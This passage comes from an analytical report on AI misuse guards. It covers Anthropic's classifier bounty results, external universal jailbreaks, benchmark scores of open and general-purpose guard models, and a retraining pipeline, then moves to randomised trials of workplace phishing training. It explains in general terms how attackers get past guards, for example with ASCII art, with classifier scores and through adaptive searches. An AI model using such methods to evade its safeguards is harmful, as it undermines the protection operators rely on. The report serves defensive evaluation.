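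The intervals for the first and final systems overlap heavily. This does not prove that the two rates are the same, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. Because the final system received far fewer attempts, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in it even if both systems were equally vulnerable.

The evidence for reading the whole exchange is somewhat better. The three later systems all read it, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. If the rates were equal, a difference at least this large in their favour would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. However, grouping the systems after seeing the results makes that figure look more convincing than it should.

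These calculations also treat every attempt as independent. But one person may send thousands of related prompts while developing a single attack, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The tests also differed in other ways. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes may have helped attackers and made the later systems look worse. Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them and made the later systems look better. The protected models changed too, but Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the guards provide most of the robustness, as the replayed prompts from 2025 suggest.

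The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the newer implementation of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it.

Even with these doubts, every system in the table held up well against the programme's human attackers. The final system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and its one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Its guard was based on one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it refused one ordinary request in 2,000. The 2025 prototype needed a guard as large as the model it protected and refused nearly half of all traffic.

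### Attackers outside the bounty programme

No participant in the programme found an attack that got answers to all eight questions past the two-stage cascade. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The rate in the table therefore covers only attacks by the programme's participants, who were a weaker group than these experts.

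Access to classifier scores may explain some of the difference between groups. Anthropic has given US and UK government testers direct access to these scores, which helped them refine their attacks. A tester who sees a score fall from 0.9 to 0.7 knows that a change helped even though the guard still blocked the prompt, while a participant in the bounty programme would have seen only that both attempts failed.

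An attack that gets past the guard can also make the protected model's answers worse, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that this effect is smaller in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), they report that jailbreaks reduced test performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The strongest automated attack they tested caused almost no loss in performance, and it evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier on at least 92% of a small set of harmful biology requests. A low success rate among bounty hunters therefore doesn't guarantee that a guard will stop a well-resourced attacker.

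Some failures are unrelated to how well the guard classifies text. During the 2025 test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the guard had raised an alarm, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a larger gap in coverage left some traffic unscreened for eleven months.

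### Newer classifiers in 2026

Anthropic now relies on guards to control who can use its strongest models and for what purposes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic set the guards cautiously when it launched the first model in this series in June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the guards sometimes caught harmless requests and were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A flagged request went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm usually meant a weaker answer, not a refusal. False alarms therefore do less harm, which allows a lower threshold. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the 5% includes requests the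 guards were right to flag, so the false-positive rate must be lower.

The safeguards also blocked harmless requests, so by August Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company still blocked work that could be used for good or harm in areas such as virology and toxicology.

Before Fable 5 launched, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours attacking its guards in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, The Hacker News reports. Yet about three weeks after the launch, Anthropic had to add a classifier against a newly reported jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. That rate is weak evidence of how well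 the classifier would block a new technique.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers newer cybersecurity guards. The guards flagged essentially all the examples in a test of ordinary harmful requests, so that test can no longer measure further improvement. Anthropic expected far fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch. But it kept a wider safety margin than for the less capable Claude Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 could do more damage if a guard failed.

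Human testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and could not produce a complete, working exploit with Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they obtained an exploit by also using a second, less capable model, although Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided.

The system card also describes attacks by AI systems. In Anthropic's test, a language model without safety training was allowed 400 calls to the protected model for each task. It could detect when a guard had blocked it and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The security company Gray Swan used an AI attacker trained on many attack strategies, including ones from its public competitions. This attacker got useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or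 borderline queries, both borderline.

These results are encouraging, but they cover the whole system, including the protected model's own refusals. The system card also does not compare the attackers' general ability with the guards'. Anthropic found no jailbreak that met its definition of critical severity, which requires an attack to be easy to find, easy to use and effective across many tasks. It still does not expect the guards to be perfectly robust.

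## How guard models do on attacks they have not seen

Anthropic can pay people to attack its guards, but many companies use another developer's guard and have to judge it by published test scores. A guard may score well only because the test resembled its training data.

### Fixed tests, held-out attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set is a list of prompts that a tester assembles once and gives to every guard. Artificial Analysis, for example, compared guards on 7,232 prompts from three collections that researchers released in 2023 and 2024. Using one set makes guards easy to compare, but developers may have trained newer guards on the same prompts, deliberately or not. Developers have also had the longest time to fix the jailbreaks in old collections.

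The way a tester writes the prompts can even raise a guard's score. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 detection systems, using some harmful prompts generated by a Mistral model. A small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems. When the researchers had a different model reword the generated prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while the other scores barely changed.

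A held-out attack is one that was absent from the guard's training. It tests whether the guard has learned what makes a request harmful or only what familiar attacks look like. Scores usually fall on these attacks, as they did when Howe and colleagues moved their gibberish strings to another part of the text.

An adaptive attacker searches for prompts that one particular guard misses. If a guard catches 99% of a test set, an attacker can study the 1% that got through and send only prompts like those. The result then depends on the guard's worst weakness, not its average performance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat most of 12 published defences.

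### Ten open guards on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guards on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. About 1,300 of the prompts came from public collections, and 145 were new. Many of the new prompts presented a request as academic research or corporate security work.

| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy, all prompts | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
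|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 7 | 82.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 | 81.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 | 62.4% | 66.2% | 27.6% | about 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 | 60.7% | 64.8% | 24.1% | about 49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 1 | 59.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% |
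| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 5 | 55.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 | 54.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 8 | 48.4% | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard (community version) | 7 | 38.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Every guard with separate results for the public and new prompts was less accurate on the new ones, but accuracy exaggerates the difference. Guards were supposed to allow only 10 of the 145 new prompts, compared with about 500 harmless prompts in the public set. A guard that allowed everything would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones.

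The columns for harmful prompts caught, calculated from Young's figures, remove this effect. The new-prompt figures are ranges because Young does not report how many of the ten harmless prompts each guard got right. Qwen3Guard caught at most 36% of the new harmful prompts, down from about 90%. WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 also did much worse. But the larger LlamaGuard 3 and Granite Guardian 3.2 caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so their lower accuracy comes mostly or entirely from the different mix of prompts.

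Young suspects that some guards had trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the new ones may have been a different kind of problem. Some of the new prompts look harmless, such as one asking which household chemicals people should never mix and another asking for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died. By Young's labels, the guards were wrong 89% of the time on the ten borderline prompts, nearly always because they allowed the request, which many operators would want them to do.

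Size does not explain the drop. Among the four guards with 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by between 26 and 57 percentage points. The smaller LlamaGuard 3 and ShieldGemma models beat their larger versions overall, but this is weak evidence that small guards are better. The 1-billion-parameter LlamaGuard correctly allowed only 64% of harmless prompts, compared with 97% for the larger one, so it may have caught more attacks by blocking more prompts of every kind. The smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy varied by 21 points with the wording of its instructions, much more than the 8-point gap between the two sizes. No guard in the test had more than 9 billion parameters, so the results do not show how a much larger one would do.

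Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of Nemotron Safety's responses and 11.1% of Granite Guardian 3.2's. An operator can reduce the danger by blocking any prompt that does not get a clear "safe" verdict, though this would also block harmless prompts that the guard fails to classify.

### General-purpose models as guards

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five specialised systems with six general-purpose models. They simply asked the general models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. Its score gives half the weight to avoiding false alarms and a quarter each to catching direct and disguised harmful requests:

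score = 0.5 × (1 − false-positive rate) + 0.25 × direct requests caught + 0.25 × disguised requests caught

All six general models outscored all five specialised systems. The table shows some of the results. The paper's headings for direct and disguised requests appear to be swapped, so the table has them the other way round to match the paper's more detailed results.

| System | Type | Direct requests caught | Disguised requests caught | False-positive rate | Score |
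|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialised software using GPT-3.5 | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The worst failures occurred partly because some tools were tested on a task they weren't designed for. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were designed to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, and a plain question about building a bomb is neither. Mariaccia and colleagues tested them on such questions anyway because a deployed system has to handle both kinds of input.

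These results cannot isolate the effect of model size. In a blog post also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the team says it does not know how many parameters most of the commercial systems have. The general models probably had more parameters, but they also had broader knowledge and different training data.

In the follow-up by Waibl and colleagues, however, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of plain harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless prompts. The best general model, gpt-oss-120B, caught 93.5%, not significantly fewer, but took nearly four times as long. A dedicated detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. This gap may overstate PIGuard's advantage, because the general models had instructions to look for harm that did not mention injection.

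General models still did better on jailbreaks. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of them and flagged 15.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. However, the five specialised systems tested on jailbreaks were all jailbreak and injection detectors. Waibl and colleagues did not include Qwen3Guard or similar guards, so the test does not show whether a small guard trained to recognise harmful content could match the general models.

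### Size, understanding or training data

Comparing related models helps distinguish between these explanations. This table, from the same study, shows the share of harmful prompts each model caught, with its false-positive rate in brackets.

| What changes | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: Qwen3Guard, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Plain requests | 92.7% (0.7%) | 94.9% (0.0%) |
| Size: gpt-oss, 20 to 120 billion | Plain requests | 61.9% (0.2%) | 93.5% (0.3%) |
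| Safety training: gpt-oss-20B to gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Plain requests | 61.9% (0.2%) | 89.0% (0.0%) |
| Size: gpt-oss, 20 to 120 billion | Jailbreaks | 67.3% (about 9%) | 88.2% (14.7%) |
| Size: Ministral, 3 to 14 billion | Jailbreaks | 74.4% (29.3%) | 68.3% (9.7%) |
| Size: Prompt Guard 2, 22 to 86 million | Jailbreaks | about 44% (26%) | about 52% (31%) |

On plain requests, safety training gave gpt-oss-20B most of the improvement that came from using a model six times as large. Training may not explain all of this gain, because the untrained model received different instructions from the trained one and gave no verdict on 276 of the 1,400 prompts, which the researchers left out of its score. But Qwen3Guard's results also suggest that training can largely make up for size. Even its 0.6-billion-parameter version, which had specialised training, did almost as well as the best systems.

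Training data therefore seems to matter most when the developer knows what to look for and can supply examples. General understanding probably helps more with disguised attacks, where the guard has to interpret an oddly written prompt. Model size does not reliably predict that understanding. The larger gpt-oss model caught many more jailbreaks than the smaller one, while the larger Ministral caught fewer than its smaller version but raised far fewer false alarms. Newer or larger versions of the general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but did not reliably catch more attacks.

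Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large often answered questions that they classified as harmful when asked separately to judge them. A second copy of the protected model could therefore be a useful, though expensive, guard, because it may flag requests that the first copy would answer.

### Repeated attempts

Even a guard that does well on unfamiliar attacks has to withstand many of them. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

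1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once passes 50% after 139 attempts and 95% after 598. A defence that halves the success rate to 0.25% only doubles the number of attempts needed to reach the same chance.

In practice, attempts are correlated. The 0.5% figure is the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. If participants spread their attempts evenly, each model faced about 565 per scenario. With an independent 0.5% chance per attempt, participants should have broken Opus 4.5 in about 35 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke it in 13. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, and rewording a failed attack often produces another failure.

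Correlation can also help the attacker. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 88% to 97% of harmful prompts in every group of jailbreak techniques except ASCII art, which spells out words in patterns of keyboard characters. It caught 11.6% of the ASCII art prompts, and 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half. If the protected model can read the pattern, an attacker who switches to ASCII art may need only a few attempts, and can then reuse the technique for other requests.

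Account bans make repeated attempts harder. If an operator closes an account after five blocked prompts, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate has about a 2.5% chance of succeeding with each account and needs about 40 accounts for 200 attempts. But with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ordinary user who sends 5,000 harmless prompts can expect five false alarms and has about a 56% chance of being banned. To avoid such bans, the operator would need to count only recent alarms or have someone review accounts before closing them.

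Rate limits give the operator time to notice an attack and update the guard, though they do not make any single attempt less likely to work. At ten attempts a day, an attacker needs 20 days to make 200 attempts. Rate limits do not stop an attacker from practising on a downloaded copy of the guard. They also do little against prompt injections on public websites, because the attacker does not need an account with the service.

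### Guards retrained on their own failures

An operator who updates a guard quickly can shorten the time for which a successful attack keeps working. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that does this for a guard with 1.7 billion parameters sold by Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen. An update works as follows:

1. Security staff confirm a new type of failure and collect at least 30 examples. Customers report some failures, and software finds others by looking for clusters of traffic unlike anything in the training data.
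2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new harmful subject, the harmless examples cover the same subject.
3. The system checks the examples and keeps all those that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones.
4. It trains a new guard on these and all the examples kept from earlier rounds, then tests it on the new threat and on older ones before release.

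The main measure is the F1 score, which is high only if the guard catches most harmful prompts and most of its alarms are correct. A new version must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier threat. The table shows six updates in chronological order.

| New threat | Score of the original guard | Score just before training on this threat | Score just after |
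|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on earlier threats helped a little with later ones, but most of the improvement came when the guard trained on the threat itself. The first five rounds of updates raised its score on mathematical disguises by 11 points, and the sixth, which included those disguises, added 28. The final version scored between 92 and 97 on separate sets of attacks built with published methods for the three kinds of disguise, and its scores on six general safety tests either improved or barely changed.

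The final guard outscored openly available guards with up to 9 billion parameters on all six threats, which again suggests that relevant training can matter more than size. But the comparison is not entirely fair. None of the open guards scored above 28 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, perhaps because their developers did not design them to block it.

Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's previous method. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. Staff had to take over. The system also handles only single requests or exchanges, so it doesn't cover requests spread over a long conversation.

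The 16 hours begin only after someone discovers a failure, so an attack that nobody notices can keep working. Ming and colleagues deliberately kept the human check at the start because an automatic system might learn from misleading traffic that an attacker planted.

They also did not test the updated guards against attackers trying to get around the update. After training on role play, the guard caught 97.7% of the role-play attacks in its test and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless prompts. An attacker who made 30 attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the guard, if the attempts were independent and no harder to catch than those in the test.

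## Field trials of phishing training

Phishing training is a close human counterpart to retraining a guard on the attacks it missed. Many organisations send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords or install harmful software, and give a short lesson to anyone who falls for one. Researchers have tested security training on tens of thousands of employees at work.

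### Two forms of training

One common form of training is a yearly course in which employees watch videos and answer quiz questions about security. The other, called embedded training, is part of a simulated phishing test. The organisation sends out a deceptive message, called a lure, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. The idea is that people learn best just after getting something wrong.

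The effect of embedded training is hard to measure without a randomly chosen group that gets no lesson. Only people who click see the lesson, and they were probably more likely than their colleagues to click next time anyway. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 tests on 19,341 university employees. Those who had clicked on one lure clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study had no untrained clickers for comparison. Depending on the statistical method, the estimated effect of clicking and seeing the lesson ranged from an 8.8-point fall to an 11.6-point rise in the chance of clicking next time. Hydari and colleagues reject both extremes as biased and think the true effect is a rise of between 1.4 and 7.1 points.

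Comparing the same employees before and after training has a different problem, because the later lures may be easier to spot. Changing the lures can easily halve or double the failure rate, even if nobody has learned anything.

### The UC San Diego Health trial

The largest randomised trial with an untrained group took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed eight monthly tests on 19,789 employees in 2023. The tests used ten different lures, and an employee failed a test by clicking the link.

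The hospital system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole trial. One group got no lesson, and anyone in it who clicked saw only a "page not found" error. The other four got either a page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions, and the content was either general or tailored to the lure that had just fooled them. The order of the lures also varied at random within each group.

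The table shows failure rates for six of the lures, with the average for all ten calculated from the published figures.

| Lure | No lesson | General page | General exercise | Tailored page | Tailored exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
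| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 20.1% | 17.3% | 16.4% | 19.4% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.0% | 27.0% | 27.4% | 26.9% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 32.0% | 29.9% |
| Average of all ten lures | 13.8% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 12.0% | 12.1% |

Employees in the four training groups failed 12.0% of the time on average, 1.7 percentage points less than those who got no lesson, so training prevented about one failure in eight. After adjusting for the lure, the month and earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training cut the odds of failing by 9.5% (95% interval 5.0% to 13.7%). UC San Diego's own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes the benefit as a 2% reduction in the likelihood of clicking, which readers could easily mistake for a relative figure.

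The choice of lure affected failure rates far more than training did. Across all employees, these rates ranged from 1.8% for the password reset to 30.8% for the vacation policy. The type of lesson made little difference, and no type was best for every lure.

The average understates the effect of a lesson on the people who saw one, because employees in the training groups saw a lesson only after failing a test. About 10% of all employees failed in the first month, and 56% had failed at least once by the eighth. If that share rose steadily, only about 30% of the training groups had seen a lesson before a typical later test. The effect on those people could therefore be roughly three times the overall difference, or 5 to 6 percentage points. But embedded training misses everyone who has not failed yet, including hundreds of employees who avoided seven lures and then fell for the eighth.

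Ho and colleagues also found that employees who had taken the mandatory yearly course recently did no better than those who had taken it longer ago. For each extra 30 days since the course, the odds of failing changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% interval 0.996 to 1.000), so if anything, employees did very slightly better as more time passed.

This result is precise, but it shows only whether a benefit faded during the year. Every employee had to take the course, so there was no untrained group. A course that helped for several years would produce the same flat line as one that never helped. Earlier studies found that what people learn from such courses fades within months, which makes a lasting benefit less likely.

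### Lessons and reminders

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, had earlier found that embedded training made employees worse at resisting phishing. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), they sent eight simulated phishing emails each to 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. A random half saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on a fake website. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions (about 4.6% of emails), compared with 2,155 (about 3.7%) in the half that saw no page.

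One possible reason is a false sense of security. In a survey after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. However, only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the survey, and it cannot show that this feeling caused the extra failures.

In a second ETH Zurich experiment, which had a better result, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the reminder that comes with it. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, they sent three lures in six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some who failed got a lesson immediately, and others got an email the next morning directing them to it. Another group got no lesson after a first failure, only a next-day email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean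 mandatory training.

The table covers employees who failed at least one test by entering login details, and shows how many of them failed again.

| What happened after a failure | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Immediate lesson | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Lesson offered the next day | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning email, no lesson at first | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Immediate lesson and warning email | 13.3% | 0.7% |

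Employees who got only the warning did about as well as those who got a lesson, and adding a lesson to the warning produced no clear improvement. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people about phishing, not by teaching them. Interviews with 25 of the employees support this. Most of those who had failed at least twice had not read the lesson, often because they were busy or understood their mistake as soon as the page appeared. The few who had read it felt they already knew the advice.

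The experiment does not prove that a reminder alone would be enough, because the warning emails also carried a threat and nobody received a neutral reminder. The numbers are also small. In the group that got nothing, 7.9% is only ten people. Promising other groups chocolate for reporting a lure changed neither failures nor reports.

If training helps mainly by reminding people, the time between tests should matter. Lain and colleagues point out that studies finding no benefit had left longer gaps between emails. The results so far fit this idea. Training helped when lures came about two weeks apart, helped a little when they were monthly at UC San Diego Health, and did harm when they were about two months apart in the first ETH Zurich study. But these studies also differed in their lures, lessons and definitions of failure, and a fading reminder would explain a lack of benefit better than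 it would explain harm.

The lesson's content may still matter. Hydari and colleagues found that clicking was followed by almost no increase in later clicks when the lesson both explained the emotion or mental shortcut that the lure had exploited and urged people to report suspicious emails. When the lesson had none of the features they studied, the increase was about 6 points. But the university did not assign these features at random, so other differences between the 17 tests could have contributed.

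Warnings on the emails had a much larger effect than any lesson. In the 15-month study, Lain and colleagues added a short warning to the lures sent to a random third of employees and a detailed one to those sent to another third. Employees clicked on about 10% of lures without a warning, 3.6% with a short one and 3.3% with a detailed one. These results probably overstate how well warnings would work in practice. The company put these warnings only on its test emails, so employees could learn that any email with a warning was a lure. A real filter would also flag some legitimate mail, and people might start to ignore the warnings.

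### Employees who barely took the training

One objection to these trials is that they tested how organisations deliver training more than whether people can learn from it. At UC San Diego Health, employees spent less than a minute on the page in over three quarters of training sessions. Between 37% and 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, depending on the type of lesson, although software that blocks the timer may account for some of them. Employees completed only 24% of sessions. Fatigue does not seem to explain the low completion rate, because employees completed first lessons about as often as later ones.

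People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who saw one but never finished it. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely both to finish exercises and to avoid lures. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation, because people who finished a page of advice showed no such advantage. But finishing an exercise meant answering every question, while finishing a page only meant reaching the button at the bottom, so the exercises may have selected more strongly for careful people.

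Even if the whole benefit came from learning and everyone finished an exercise, a lure that fooled 30% of people would still fool about 26%.

A trial of mandatory training addresses this objection more directly. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. The company randomly assigned about 6,000 to watch lectures and take a quiz, and another 6,000 to do the same and then practise on sample phishing emails. It tracked whether they finished the training. A third group of 462 had no training until after the study. Each employee then received one lure within three months.

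Trained employees clicked on phishing links 10.5% of the time and untrained ones 9.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that making people finish a course is not enough, though people can finish one without paying much attention.

The small untrained group makes the result less conclusive than the paper's title implies. Calculated from the published rates, the 95% interval for the effect of training runs from about a 2-point fall in clicks to a 3.5-point rise. That range includes a benefit as large as the 1.7 points at UC San Diego Health. Training also looked more helpful on the hardest lures than on the easiest ones, where it seemed to increase clicking. The test for such a difference gave p = 0.014, which would usually count as significant, but Rozema and Davis treat the pattern as marginal. It depends on very few untrained people at each level of difficulty.

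Evidence on forcing repeat clickers to train is weaker still. In the six-week study, Lain and colleagues found no significant benefit from mandatory training after a second failure. Their published percentages work out to 2 of 21 people failing all three tests in the group facing mandatory training, compared with 10 of 40 in the group that got nothing. The difference favours training, but the groups are far too small to settle the question. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, describes a 2019 Harvard study in which a healthcare organisation required training for employees who had clicked on at least five of 15 lures. They remained more likely to click than their colleagues. However, those colleagues had clicked less often from the start, so the comparison cannot show how the repeat clickers would have done without training.

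### Larger effects elsewhere

At least one large field experiment had a clearly positive result. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019) tested more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry. Some received information about phishing, some experienced a simulated attack, and some had both. Information and experience each substantially reduced the share of employees who gave away their password in a later test, but combining them worked no better than either alone.

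Baillon and colleagues measured whether people gave away their passwords, which is a more serious mistake than clicking. The UC San Diego Health trial counted people as failing even if they clicked out of curiosity and left the fake website without giving away a password. In the six-week ETH Zurich study, an immediate lesson made no significant difference to clicks but reduced the number of people who repeatedly entered their login details. Trials that count only clicks may therefore miss some of the benefit of training.

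Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg combined 69 studies of all kinds of security training in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (2024). They measured effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Effect (d) | 95% interval |
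|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

Training clearly improves what people know and how they feel about security. The interval for its effect on behaviour includes both no benefit and a large one, so it is too wide to support Prümmer and colleagues' description of the result as a "clear inability" of current training to change behaviour.

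The 9.5% reduction in odds at UC San Diego Health equals a d of about 0.06 under a standard conversion, far below the meta-analysis's central estimate for behaviour. The meta-analysis could not include that trial or the more recent ones because its last search for studies was in August 2023, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*.

The gap between knowledge and behaviour may explain why training looks much more effective in laboratory studies than in field trials. Laboratory volunteers know that the subject is security, and they spend time on the material (15 minutes in one study). An employee with a full inbox may know the same advice but not think of it when a phishing email arrives.

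Some of the benefit seen in the laboratory also fades. Cybersecurity Dive cites a 2020 study in which people were better at telling real emails from fraudulent ones immediately after training and four months later, but after six months were no better than before the training. If they were trained once a year, such people would be without the benefit for about half the year.

### Reporting as a shared defence

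One employee who reports a phishing email in time can protect others who would not recognise it, because the security team can delete the remaining copies or block the fake website. Lain and colleagues tested this idea in the 15-month study by giving employees a button for reporting suspicious emails.

Employees reported about 9% of the lures. Around 10% of those reports came within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. If 100 employees receive the same email and report independently at these rates, the chance that at least one does so within five minutes is

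1 − (1 − 0.094 × 0.10)^100 ≈ 61%

and it rises to about 85% within 15 minutes. With 1,000 recipients, a report within five minutes is almost certain. An individual who misses nine lures in ten can therefore still be part of a useful alarm system.

Employees kept reporting emails at a steady rate throughout the study. About 68% of the reports were correct, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam also count. Software checked the reports first, so security staff had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day, even though about 21,000 employees had the reporting button. In the last five months, employees' reports exposed 252 large, real phishing campaigns.

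Someone may click on a lure before anyone reports it, which limits how much reporting can help. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 lures that received both. The report came first for nine of them, typically by about half an hour. An organisation would need to respond quickly, probably with automated tools, to use that lead.

There is little evidence that training improves reporting. In the same trial, 9.7% of trained employees reported their lure, compared with 8.9% of untrained ones, but the difference was not significant. Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing a lesson raised the chance of reporting the next lure by about 0.8 percentage points. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting. The large benefit in the ETH Zurich study came from having many employees and an easy way to report, so it does not depend on training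 making each employee harder to deceive.

Collective reporting also works best when many people receive the same message. If an attacker sends a lure to only one person, the organisation has just a 9% chance of getting a report. Security staff may also have no identical copies to find if an attacker uses AI to write a different lure for every employee.

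## Whether training helps people against more skilled manipulators

Most lures in the workplace trials were template emails sent to many employees. A more skilled attacker can research one person and write a message just for them, or talk to them and answer each doubt. A failure rate averaged over templates does not show whether training still helps against such an attacker.

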